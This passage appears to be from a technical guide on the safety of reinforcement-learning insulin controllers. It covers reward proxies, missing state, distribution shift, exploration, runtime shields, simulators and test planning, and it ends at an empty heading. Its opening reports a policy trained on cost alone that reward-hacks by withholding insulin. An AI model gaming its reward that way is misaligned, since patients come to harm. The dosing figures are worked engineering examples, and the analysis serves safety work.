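Training on cost alone made the health score about eight times worse because of how the benchmark calculates cost. The formula given by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues charges 32 cents for a unit of insulin and about 13 cents for each reading below 70 mg/dL. High glucose costs nothing unless the simulated patient dies, which adds an enormous penalty. The cheapest approach is therefore to give only enough insulin to keep the patient alive.

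Penalising unusual doses didn't help, because a slightly smaller dose at every step looks harmless each time while glucose drifts far out of range. The more successful penalty compares everything the two policies encounter:

training score = proxy reward − λ × √χ², with λ = σ × √(1 − *r*²)

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and doses departs from the starting policy's, σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the starting policy, and *r* is the correlation between the two rewards. The square root in λ is 0.44 when *r* is 0.9 and 0.87 when *r* is 0.5, so a worse proxy keeps the new policy closer to the starting one.

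No manufacturer would train an insulin controller on cost alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often reward hacking would occur in practice. It does show that a measure that tracks health under one controller can fail to do so under another. Time in range is a more tempting proxy with a similar flaw, since it scores glucose readings of 69 and 30 mg/dL the same.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) also point out that the earlier method used the intended reward to choose the penalty's strength, which a developer who has only the flawed proxy reward can't do. They instead train against the worst reward that would still correlate with the proxy to a chosen degree. In their glucose runs, the software that looks for unfamiliar situations found none, but they warn that it may have missed rare events and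 leave handling those events as an open problem. Severe lows are rare events, so the results don't yet establish that the method is safe for insulin dosing.

Developers can also ask a language model to write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had Gemini 3 write rewards and compared how these and the benchmark's health reward ranked 500 simulated 20-day records. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Given a description that a careful person might write, the model's rewards averaged 0.27, which corresponds to ordering about 64% of pairs of records the same way as the health reward. A much more detailed description gave 0.21.

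The researchers got better results by splitting the work between the model and a separate program. The model proposed a few measurable features, then compared pairs of imagined outcomes, and the program fitted the weights to those choices. This reached about 0.85, or 92% of pairs. They didn't train any policies on these rewards, so the resulting doses are unknown. But a safety team can use the same check by having clinicians rank simulated days and seeing whether the reward ranks them the same way.

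### Why the current reading is not enough

Most reinforcement-learning methods assume that the policy receives a sufficient state, meaning a description of the present that makes the past irrelevant for predicting the future. A glucose reading alone is not a sufficient state. Two users can both be steady at 180 mg/dL, one with no insulin on board and the other with three units taken an hour ago. They need different doses, but a policy that receives only the reading has to give them the same one.

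In *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023) traced this to the way drugs keep acting after the step in which the patient receives them. They found that most earlier glucose studies had treated the current reading as sufficient, and that those which added past doses usually added only the latest one. Their remedy is to give the policy a running total of insulin still at work:

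effective insulin now = λ × effective insulin one step ago + last dose

In this formula, λ is the fraction of the effect that remains after one step (unrelated to the λ in the penalty above). If half of the effect remains after an hour, λ is 0.944 for a five-minute step, and three units from an hour ago count as 1.5. The policy can now distinguish the two users. In simulation, a learner with this addition clearly outperformed a basic one and did about as well as a network with its own memory, while needing much less computing time and storage. The glucose test used a single virtual patient.

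The formula treats a dose as strongest immediately and fading from then on, which is a weakness for safety. Blauw and colleagues put the peak at roughly 90 minutes and say that some action can last eight hours. The formula gives the same total for 1.5 units given just now and three units given an hour ago, although almost all of the newer dose's effect is still to come. A long enough list of individual doses would distinguish the two cases. The benchmark's policies receive four hours of readings and doses, so they can miss the remaining effect of an earlier dose.

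A record of doses cannot show food, exercise or illness. Suppose a policy receives the same rising glucose trace from nine people who have started a meal and one who has eaten glucose tablets. It has to treat all ten alike, and a meal-sized dose may earn the best average reward even though it overdoses the person who took the tablets. More training on the same inputs won't change this. The designer has to either supply more information, for example through an optional announcement by the user, or make the policy give smaller doses until the reason for a rise is clearer.

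### Conditions and patients missing from training

Distribution shift is a difference between conditions in training and in use. The network still outputs a dose when its inputs are very different from those in the simulator, but training has not tested whether that dose makes sense.

Pressure on the sensor is a plausible example. A user rolls onto the sensor at 3 a.m., and the reading falls to 60 mg/dL while true glucose stays at 120. When they roll off, the reading climbs back within minutes. If the simulated sensor never produced such a rebound, the most similar pattern in the policy's training data may be the start of a large meal, and the policy doses for one.

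The rule for ending a simulation can also leave gaps in a policy's training. In the reward that Basu and colleagues designed, an episode ends with a penalty of 100 points as soon as glucose leaves the range 70–200 mg/dL. The penalty discourages the policy from leaving the range, but ending the episode means it gets no training on what to do afterwards. If someone replaced a blocked infusion set at 280 mg/dL, the policy would have to choose a dose for a condition that never occurred in training. A developer who wants to use the policy outside a clinic would have to let some episodes continue after glucose leaves the range, or start some outside it.

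People also vary in ways that simulators don't reproduce. Bequette and colleagues report that one participant in hotel trials of their controller exercised at three o'clock on two consecutive days with a similar amount of insulin on board. On the first day the participant's glucose went low and they needed carbohydrate, but on the second the exercise had little effect.

Patients who are rare in the training data face a further problem, because training rewards the best average. Suppose that in 29 of 30 virtual patients one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, and in the last it lowers glucose by 100. All are steady at 180 mg/dL and the policy can't yet tell them apart. Using the clinical risk index on the final glucose value:

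| Dose for everyone | 29 typical patients end at | Sensitive patient ends at | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 units | 140 | 80 | 1.7 |
| 1.3 units | 128 | 50 | 1.3 |

Training pushes the policy toward 1.3 units, the dose that lowers the sensitive patient's glucose below 54 mg/dL. A policy with a long enough history could identify this patient as unusual from earlier doses, but only if training included enough such patients to make the distinction worth learning.

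Patients who are missing altogether, perhaps because the simulator has no pregnant women or people taking steroids, don't affect the average. Bequette and colleagues found the FDA-accepted simulator of little use for tuning their controller, because they cared most about the extreme patients for whom it failed, and the FDA had accepted the simulator only at the population level. Researchers have since built a benchmark that measures how much less safe a policy is on patients it never trained on.

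Developers can reduce the problem by training on more varied patients, giving rare ones more weight, or optimizing for the worst-served patient instead of the average one. Each change usually makes the policy more cautious with everyone else, so typical users may spend more time with high glucose.

### Doses the policy tries in order to learn

A policy can't learn that a different dose works better unless it sometimes gives one. Trying different doses is called exploration, and most training methods do it by adding randomness to the action.

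How far this changes the dose depends on how the software turns actions into insulin. In the exponential formula from Huang and colleagues, an action of 0.5 delivers 3.4 units in five minutes, which might be reasonable at the start of a meal. Random noise of 0.3 in either direction looks even-handed, but the doses it leads to are not:

| Action | Insulin in five minutes |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 units |
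| 0.5 | 3.4 units |
| 0.8 | 11.2 units |

The possible overdose is far larger than the possible underdose, and the two noisy doses average about 6 units instead of 3.4. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra 7.8 units in the worst case would lower it by 390 mg/dL.

A manufacturer that trains only in simulation and then freezes the weights avoids most of the risks of learning on patients. However, many trained policies assign probabilities to a range of possible doses, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. If an engineer forgets to switch off this random selection before release, the frozen policy will keep exploring on patients. Switching it off, so that the policy always gives its central dose, produces a slightly different controller from the one that was trained, so the manufacturer has to test the version that will ship.

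### A policy that keeps learning

Insulin needs change over weeks and years, so there is a good case for letting a device adapt. Blauw and colleagues argue that automatic adjustment over days is safer than waiting for a patient or clinician to notice that the settings are out of date. They were writing about individual parameters such as insulin sensitivity, not a policy that updates all its weights, but in both cases the software learns from records that a fault may have corrupted.

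Suppose an infusion set leaks and delivers half of each dose for two days. The user's glucose really falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, but the record shows 25, so the policy learns to give twice as much. The user then fits a new set. At 180 mg/dL, with a target of 110, the policy gives 70 ÷ 25 = 2.8 units instead of 1.4, and all of it arrives:

180 − (2.8 × 50) = 40 mg/dL

The device is working correctly by then. The glucose reading is accurate, and the dose is dangerous because the new infusion set delivers it in full. Illness could have a similar effect if the policy learns to give more insulin during a week of infection and continues after the patient recovers.

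A designer can limit the damage by adapting only a few bounded settings instead of the weights, excluding data from around a suspected infusion set failure, and keeping each earlier version for the device to return to. Glucose that swings from high to low and back is a warning sign, since Blauw and colleagues note that such swings typically come from overdosing. The manufacturer's rules on changing the policy determine whether it may release an update.

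### Working back from one unsafe dose

When a test or an incident produces an unsafe dose, the team can feed the recorded inputs back into the policy and change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | Simulate the unsafe dose and a safer one, then compare their rewards | The unsafe dose earns more | The safer dose earns more |
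| Past insulin missing from the inputs | Keep the glucose trace and change the earlier doses | The new dose barely changes | The new dose falls as insulin on board rises |
| Food or exercise missing from the inputs | Retrain in simulation with the true values included | The unsafe dose disappears | It remains |
| Distribution shift | Look for similar cases in the training data, then retrain with more of them | There were few, and retraining fixes the dose | There were many |
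| Exploration | Run identical inputs many times | The dose varies | The dose is always the same |
| Continued adaptation | Run the same inputs through older weights | The older version gives a safer dose | Every version gives the same dose |

A team can use a record to work out what the policy would have done differently at one moment, but not what would have happened next, because a different dose would have changed the later glucose readings. To estimate those readings, the team depends on a simulated patient, which may lack the feature that caused the problem. "Similar" training inputs are also hard to define when each input contains 48 readings and 48 doses, so a team can rarely rule out distribution shift completely.

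More than one check may also be positive. When the user rolled off the sensor, the reading was false, the training data contained no such pattern, and the controller couldn't distinguish the recovery from a meal using its inputs. Better detection of pressure on the sensor would prevent that dose, but the same policy could still give a meal-sized dose to someone who had just eaten glucose tablets.

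## Setting operating limits and enforcing them while the device runs

Even after a team fixes every cause of unsafe doses it has found, a trained policy will probably have others. The manufacturer can reduce the harm from these by restricting when the policy may set the dose and how much it may give. These operating limits protect patients only if the device can detect when it has reached one and has a safer action to take.

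### Writing a limit that software can check

A usable limit specifies something that the device can measure or a person can confirm, the value at which the limit applies, and what happens then. A programmer couldn't implement "Use the policy only while the sensor is reliable," for example. The values in this table are examples for an imaginary device, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

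| Limit | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Adults with type 1 diabetes who are not pregnant and take 20–80 units a day | The clinic doesn't prescribe the device, or withdraws it |
| Valid sensor data | Sensor fitted at least 12 hours ago, latest reading less than 10 minutes old | The device ignores the reading |
| Glucose range | 70–300 mg/dL | Below it, the device stops insulin and alerts the user. Above it, the device enters the fallback mode and asks for a check of the infusion set and ketones |
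| Insulin on board | No dose may take projected glucose below 70 mg/dL | The device reduces the dose |
| Maximum dose | Three units an hour above basal | The device reduces the dose |
| Time without good data | 15 minutes | The device enters the fallback mode |
| Fallback mode | A stored basal rate | The policy resumes after three valid readings in a row |

The maximum dose determines how long a fault can last before it injures someone. Suppose a user is at 150 mg/dL with no extra insulin on board, and each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL.

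extra insulin that would take glucose to 54 = (150 − 54) ÷ 50 = 1.92 units

A faulty policy that doses at a cap of three units an hour above basal delivers 1.9 extra units of insulin in 38 minutes. At a cap of 12 units an hour, it delivers the same amount in less than ten minutes. A low cap therefore leaves more time for an alarm to wake someone who can stop the pump. But a person who eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs six units would wait two hours for the full dose at three units an hour. In a hybrid loop, a meal announcement can raise the cap for that meal. A fully closed loop has no meal announcements, so its designer has to accept either higher glucose after meals or less time to catch a fault.

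### What each limit takes off the list of hazards

Each limit stops the policy from running in certain contexts, so the team no longer has to examine what the policy would do there. But the user still encounters those contexts, and the limit usually adds new entries for the team to examine.

| Limit | Entries the team can remove for the policy | Entries the team has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Doses for children | A clinician prescribes the device to someone outside the limits |
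| Valid sensor data | Corrections based on a new sensor's errors | Twelve hours of fallback treatment after each sensor change |
| Glucose range | Insulin given during a measured low | The policy resumes with a wrong figure for insulin on board |
| Insulin on board and maximum dose | Doses above the cap | Too little insulin after a large meal |
| Time without good data | Doses based on an hour-old reading | Repeated switching as the signal comes and goes |

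The team can remove an entry from the list only if something reliably enforces the limit. Software can reject an old reading, but it can't detect that a user has become pregnant, so the entries for pregnancy have to stay. The team also has to name the clinician or user who would stop the policy.

### Eight algorithms on unfamiliar patients

Setting an eligibility limit assumes the policy works for everyone who meets the limit. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested that assumption by using eight learning algorithms on simulated patients. All eight train under a cost limit. Some add a penalty for breaking it, others correct each update that would break it, and one alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost.

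The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with a pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one. For each of these three combinations, it has ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, making nine groups of ten patients. The researchers trained each policy on a single patient, then tested it for seven simulated days on the other nine patients in the same group. They repeated this with three random starting points.

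Unlike a fully closed loop, the controller recommends meals and boluses while the simulator holds basal insulin at a fixed rate, and the policy receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal. The simulator also blocks any bolus when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, within an hour of the previous bolus, or after the eighth bolus of the day. Even the policies described as unshielded therefore ran under these hard limits.

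| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk index, training → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 → 20.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
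| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |

Seven algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range, or roughly two to three hours a day, on patients they had not been trained on. PCPO lost nothing because it had failed to learn a useful policy. The researchers give a risk index below 5 and time in range above 80% as examples of safety requirements. The seven algorithms met both requirements on their training patients but neither on the unseen ones.

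Part of the drop may have occurred because some of the unseen patients are harder to control than the ones the researchers chose for training. They didn't check this by training a policy on each unseen patient for comparison. Training on a single patient is also a severe test, and a manufacturer would use many more patients.

The result still matters for eligibility because the unseen patients shared the training patient's diabetes type and age group, so a limit based on age and diagnosis would have admitted all of them. They differed in traits that a prescription form doesn't record, such as insulin sensitivity and how fast they absorb food. A manufacturer could look for these differences by running the policy for two weeks without delivering its doses, while the user's existing treatment continues. If the proposed doses would often break the insulin-on-board limit, the clinic has a reason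 not to let the policy control dosing.

### A shield that forecasts each dose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, software that checks proposed actions while the policy runs. The shield pairs each of the boluses the policy is most likely to choose with every available meal size, and a neural network forecasts glucose for the next two hours under each pair. The network fits the forecast to the patient by using that patient's recent data to compute a weighted mix of several learned glucose patterns.

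The response depends on current glucose:

- Below 60 mg/dL, the shield pushes the policy towards 15 grams of rescue carbohydrate and away from any bolus.
- From 60 to just under 80 mg/dL, it makes no forecasts.
- From 80 mg/dL upwards, it penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above a second threshold, set somewhat below 180.

A separate rule discourages all but the two smallest bolus levels while glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

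The shield improved time in range for most algorithms. The largest gains, 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO, were in type 2 diabetes with a pump. In type 1 diabetes, the same two algorithms gained 8.1 and 4.7 points. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, but their eight results average about 4.5. Their figure roughly matches the average without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms the shield didn't help. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, time in range improved for all eight algorithms, but glucose became more variable under three.

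Some of the benefit may come from the meals the shield recommends. When the shield predicts low blood sugar, it can recommend a meal, which the simulated patient always ate in the main tests, whereas an insulin pump can only withhold insulin. When the simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, PPO-Lag's gain across all diabetes types fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.0 points, while CRPO's fell from 9.2 to 2.9. For each of these tests, the researchers reported results at the penalty strength that gave the best time in range, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

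The shield was active on 17–34% of decisions, depending on the algorithm. That makes it a main part of the controller, so a manufacturer would have to test the policy and shield together. Forecasting also made the simulations 33 to 41 times slower. A device that decides every five minutes has time for the extra computation, but a pump may have a much weaker processor than the servers used in the study.

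### What the theorem guarantees

The paper includes a theorem about low glucose. It assumes that the forecast is reliable in a specific sense. With probability at least 1 − α, the forecast must never exceed true glucose by more than a margin ε during the next two hours. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then:

P(true glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL for two hours) ≥ 1 − α

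With a margin of 10 mg/dL, the shield's threshold is 80 mg/dL. If the forecast meets this threshold and is at most 10 mg/dL too high, true glucose is at least 80 − 10 = 70 mg/dL.

The guarantee applies to one decision, and the device makes 288 a day. Adding up the error probabilities gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one forecast fails during the day, which mathematicians call a union bound:

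chance of at least one failure ≤ 288 × α

To keep this below 5%, α must be no more than 0.05 ÷ 288, or about 0.00017. With an error probability of 1% per decision, the bound is 2.88, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The true daily risk would be lower than the bound because neighbouring forecasts overlap and most are far from the threshold, but the theorem doesn't establish how much lower.

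The margin of 10 mg/dL is also too small for such a low error probability. Kwon and colleagues set it at roughly twice the network's root-mean-square error, which they give as 4.4 mg/dL. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a forecast for a single moment is more than 10 mg/dL too high about 1.2% of the time, or about 70 times the permitted rate. The chance of at least one such error in two hours is higher.

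The margin looks worse when errors are broken down by patient group. The average error for type 1 patients was 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children, compared with the overall average of 2.8 reported elsewhere in the paper. The researchers don't explain the difference. With the adult figure and the same normal distribution, more than a quarter of forecasts would be over 10 mg/dL too high. Reducing the share of forecasts that overshoot by more than the margin to 0.00017 would require a margin of about 58 mg/dL and a shield threshold near 128. Someone whose target is 110 would then get hardly any correction insulin.

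The shield in the simulations also departs from the one in the theorem. It lowers the probability of a risky action instead of excluding it. The researchers subtract 5, 10 or 15 from the action's score before converting scores to probabilities, which multiplies its odds by e⁻⁵, e⁻¹⁰ or e⁻¹⁵. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90%, the weakest penalty reduces this to about 5.7%:

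(0.9 × 0.0067) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1) ≈ 0.057

The strongest penalty reduces it to about three in a million. A manufacturer could instead forbid the dose, as long as at least one permitted action always remains.

The published rules have another weakness when glucose is high. At 220 mg/dL, every forecast starts above the upper threshold, so every pair the shield checks gets the same penalty. Equal penalties cancel out, so a stacked correction is as likely, relative to a safe one, as it would be without the shield. Doses outside the checked set get no penalty and become more likely. Lows still became less frequent in the simulations, so if the software has this problem, it didn't eliminate the benefit. The problem would be easy to fix by penalising a forecast low much more heavily than a forecast high.

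### Simple rules against forecasts

For comparison, the researchers built a shield from fixed rules, similar to the low-glucose suspend in commercial pumps. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the shield requires rescue carbohydrate and blocks boluses. It also blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. When glucose is above 250 mg/dL and insulin on board is under two units, it forces a correction.

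These are the results for two of the algorithms in type 1 diabetes. The rows don't add up to 100% because the figures for lows and highs are event frequencies, not shares of time.

| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Lows, below 70 mg/dL | Highs, above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, forecasts | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
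| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag, forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules sharply reduced low glucose but produced many more highs. The rule for falling glucose may be one reason. If someone's glucose is 95 mg/dL and drifting down when they start a lunch with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the rule blocks the meal dose until their glucose starts to rise. Forced corrections can also push glucose too low, which triggers rescue carbohydrate and sends glucose back up.

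A safety team might judge the fixed rules less harshly than Kwon and colleagues, who treat them as a failure because the overall risk index usually got worse. With all eight algorithms, the rules produced fewer lows in type 1 diabetes than the forecasts did, and severe lows are the more urgent danger. The rules also don't depend on a forecasting network that could be wrong. A designer could keep the rule that stops insulin during a low, drop the forced corrections, and leave less urgent decisions to the forecasts.

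### Earlier monitors and the 2026 safety limiter

Some earlier monitors took their rules directly from hazard analysis. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues fitted the thresholds in their STPA-based rules to each simulated patient, using runs with deliberately introduced faults. Their monitor replaced doses that broke a rule, and it prevented 54% of the hazards.

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) combines such rules with neural networks. Two networks forecast glucose over the next 30 minutes and the next two hours. If either predicts a hazard, a path-planning algorithm from robotics finds a gradual route back to the target range, and another network calculates the doses needed to follow it. Training uses the rules to penalize networks that propose the wrong kind of action.

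The researchers introduced faults into two existing controllers, for example by adding 32 or 64 mg/dL to the glucose value used by the software or setting the insulin rate to zero. Of 17,640 simulated nights, 6,545 ended in a hazard, which they defined as glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. They then reran those nights with different safeguards:

| Safeguard | Hazards mitigated |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 50.9% |
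| Neural networks without the rules | 52.7% |
| KnowSafe | 92.8% |

Zhou and colleagues explain that the rules give the direction of a correction but not its size, while the networks give a size but their output sometimes violates the rules. Glucose fell below 54 mg/dL in 370 runs under the rules alone and in none with KnowSafe.

The 92.8% comes from easy conditions, though. The simulated patients neither ate nor exercised during the night, the monitor received accurate sensor data, and the researchers trained a separate network for each patient on the same kinds of fault used in the tests. Neither controller used reinforcement learning. The study shows the value of combining rules with forecasts, but it doesn't show how well KnowSafe would contain a learned policy during meals.

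The safety limiter that Huang and colleagues published in January 2026 checks a learned policy. While the policy trains, a second network learns to predict the patient's glucose. Once this network's typical error falls below 15 mg/dL, the software starts using it for model predictive control. At each decision, the software simulates 30 possible dose sequences over the next 30 minutes, discards the unsafe ones and gives the first dose of the best remaining sequence. The policy also learns from these choices, which speeds up its training.

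In ten simulated adults, time in range was 72.5% with the limiter and 70.0% without it, a difference of about 37 minutes a day. A standard regimen with announced meals reached 69.9%. Patients with the limiter spent 1.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 0.9% on the standard regimen, although time below 54 mg/dL was about equal. In ten simulated children, the standard regimen did better. Each patient's policy was trained only on that patient, so unlike Kwon and colleagues' study, this one doesn't test policies on unfamiliar patients.

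The paper is inconsistent about which sequences count as unsafe. In one passage, the method discards those that fall below 54 mg/dL, while in another it discards those that fall below 70 or rise above 250. If no safe sequence remains, a backup formula multiplies the policy's dose by a factor that grows with current glucose and how fast it is rising. The factor is lower at night and zero below 54 mg/dL. Under the second definition, a glucose of 260 and rising would trigger the backup, and during the day the formula would more than double the policy's dose. The formula has no term for insulin on board, so it could double a correction that was already too large.

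Forecast length is a problem for both 2026 designs. In the earlier stacked correction example, a user is at 180 mg/dL with one unit still active from a dose given two hours ago, and the policy adds 1.4 units. We assume that insulin acts evenly over four hours, each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the user doesn't eat.

| Check for low glucose | Looks ahead | Lowest glucose it finds | Threshold | Result |
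|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 30 minutes | 159 | 54 or 70 | Allows the dose |
| Kwon and colleagues | Two hours | 95 | 80 | Allows the dose |
| Insulin-on-board limit | Until all insulin has acted | 60 | 70 | Reduces the dose to 1.2 units |

The two-hour forecast would first drop below 80 about 50 minutes after the dose, when the pump can't take the insulin back. Real insulin doesn't act evenly, so the exact values would differ, but much of a dose's effect comes after the first half hour. The simple limit catches this case because it counts all the insulin still to act. A device needs both checks, because a forecast can predict a temporary low when insulin acts faster than food and the limit can't.

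### How limits fail

Every limit that blocks insulin can cause the missing-insulin hazard or prolonged high glucose. For example, the simulator that Kwon and colleagues used caps boluses at eight a day, which leaves the ninth meal or snack without a dose. Safeguards can also act when nothing is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested their safeguard, KnowSafe, on 11,095 nights that had no hazard. It intervened on 5.4% of them and caused no new hazards. A single neural network tested for comparison intervened on 96.9% and caused a hazard on 21.3%. A team should therefore test each limit on ordinary days as well as dangerous ones, and limit how long the device may withhold insulin.

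A shield depends on its forecasts, which are likely to be least accurate when the user's body changes. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate their forecasts. Fitting the forecast to each patient's recent data reduced its average error by only 1–10%. The shield may also share the policy's weaknesses. If a sensor reads 40% too high, both receive the same false value. If both were trained on data from the same simulator, neither has learned from events the simulator omits.

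The device can check the model by comparing each forecast with the glucose it later measures. Suppose the shield's margin is 10 mg/dL and three of the last ten two-hour forecasts were too high by more than 10 mg/dL. The margin is too small for this user today, so the device should switch to a mode that doesn't depend on the model. This check needs a working sensor, and it detects the problem only after some forecasts have failed.

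**Rapid switching.** Sensor noise can move a reading back and forth across a threshold, making the device change mode every few minutes. Kwon and colleagues found that their shield over-reacted near the boundary, repeatedly recommending rescue carbohydrate, so they paused forecasting between 60 and 80 mg/dL. The pause makes the device steadier but removes a safeguard when the user is closest to a low. If a small bolus would take glucose to 65, the shield penalises it when the user is at 81 but not when they are at 79.

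A better solution is to use different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. For example, the device could stop insulin below 70 mg/dL and let the policy resume only after glucose has stayed above 90 mg/dL for 15 minutes. If it still switches more than three times in an hour, it could remain in the fallback mode and alert the user. The record of insulin on board has to carry over at every switch, or the new mode may give more insulin for high glucose that the old mode has already treated.

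**An unsafe fallback.** Zhou and colleagues point out that shutting down the pump interrupts treatment, and that a person who has to take over may not have enough time to act. No single fallback is right for every trigger:

| Trigger | Possible fallback | How it could harm the user |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose below 70 mg/dL | Stop insulin for up to two hours | Insulin stays off after the low has passed |
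| No valid sensor data for 15 minutes | Give the stored basal rate | The rate is out of date, or a meal gets no insulin |
| Unreliable forecasts but good sensor data | Use a simpler, hand-designed controller | Its settings no longer fit the user |
| Glucose rising for 90 minutes despite large doses | Give the stored basal rate and ask for a new infusion set | Nobody responds, and no insulin arrives |

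The stored basal rate is easy to neglect because a neural-network policy may not need one, so a clinician would have to set it and keep it current solely for the fallback mode. If the stored rate is 1.0 unit an hour but the user has lost weight and now needs 0.7, the pump delivers 2.4 units too many over an eight-hour night without sensor data. At 50 mg/dL per unit, the excess could lower glucose by as much as 120 mg/dL. Every week, the device could compare the stored rate with the policy's average overnight dose and flag any large difference for the clinic to review.

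Manual dosing is the weakest fallback for a fully closed loop, because some users will be out of practice and others will never have learned to count carbohydrates. The manufacturer can instead design for a user who does nothing. It can simulate starting the fallback at midnight, with varying amounts of insulin on board and nobody responding to alarms, and record how long each simulated patient stays out of the hazardous states. If the shortest time is three hours, the device has to wake someone well before then and give them instructions that don't require calculating a dose.

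## Testing the controller in simulation

In a simulator, a team can run thousands of overnight tests that it can't run on a person, such as one that combines a faulty sensor, a leaking infusion set and a large dinner. The results depend on how well the simulated bodies resemble real ones, so a reviewer has to know how engineers modeled them.

### What a virtual patient is

A virtual patient is a list of numbers, called parameters, that describe one particular body, including how strongly insulin acts on the liver. Engineers put these parameters into a set of equations that describe how any body handles glucose and insulin. The most widely used set of equations is the UVA/Padova model, from the universities of Virginia and Padova. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the model as having 26 free parameters.

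The model divides the body into compartments and calculates how much glucose and insulin moves between them. In words, its central equation is:

change in blood glucose = output from the liver + absorption from food − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss through the kidneys − net flow into other tissues

Insulin acts on two of these terms. It reduces the liver's output and makes muscle and fat use more glucose, which they draw from the blood. Further equations model how each dose is delayed under the skin and how food moves through the stomach and gut. At every step, the simulator calculates the new glucose level, adds the sensor's lag and error, passes the reading to the controller and sends the controller's dose through a model of the pump.

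Kovatchev and colleagues created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing parameters at random. According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), the developers had reliable distributions only for adults without diabetes. They kept the spread of those distributions and shifted the averages to represent type 1 diabetes, then shifted them again for children and adolescents.

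The 2013 version improved the simulator's behaviour at low glucose and added the hormone glucagon. It also rejects implausible patients, including statistical outliers and any adult for whom one unit of insulin covers more than 30 grams of carbohydrate. These rules may exclude some rare but real patients, including people who are very sensitive to insulin, who are the easiest to overdose.

### What the FDA accepted

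In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop controllers. Three months later it allowed a trial in people for which all the evidence on the algorithm's safety and effectiveness came from simulation. Kovatchev and colleagues stress that simulation can rule out bad controllers but can't replace clinical trials.

Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions "for a single meal scenario only", which is also narrower than many papers imply. The parameters in those versions don't change over time, so the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues extended the model to cover one day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018).

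Reinforcement-learning studies often simulate many days, and they often use Simglucose, a free Python version of the simulator with 30 virtual patients. When Huang and colleagues introduce Simglucose, they cite the FDA's approval of the original but don't mention the single-meal limit. A manufacturer that relied on a ten-day Simglucose test would have to show separately that the software is credible for that use. In 2023, the FDA published guidance on how to do this. The guidance covers models built from physics or physiology but not standalone machine-learning models, according to the FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program*, so a patient simulator that is itself a neural network would not be covered.

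### Disturbing one phase at a time

A policy that does well on ordinary simulated days may fail when something goes wrong. *RL-STPA*, the April 2026 method that divides a task into phases, tests for this by making conditions steadily worse within each phase. The disturbances affect sensors (noise, delay, a blocked view), actuators (slow or inaccurate responses) and surroundings (wind, fog, moving obstacles). The policy trains on the whole task, but each phase has its own starting point and score.

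The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone. For the obstacle phase, they started the drone at a fixed distance from a tree and flew it 20 times in each condition:

| Wind | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Even without wind, the drone sometimes flew closer to the tree than its safety limit allowed, although every flight counted as a success. A team testing insulin doses should likewise score both time in range and the hazards it has defined.

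Based on the results, the researchers set an operating limit of 4.5 m/s for this drone and trained it further, adding practice at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close. They didn't report whether the retrained drone flew better.

They also acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee and can miss rare cases. Twenty flights are too few even for the conditions they tested. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 22%, and no failures with a rate of about 14%. This evidence is too weak to set an operating limit for an insulin controller.

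### A test plan for insulin

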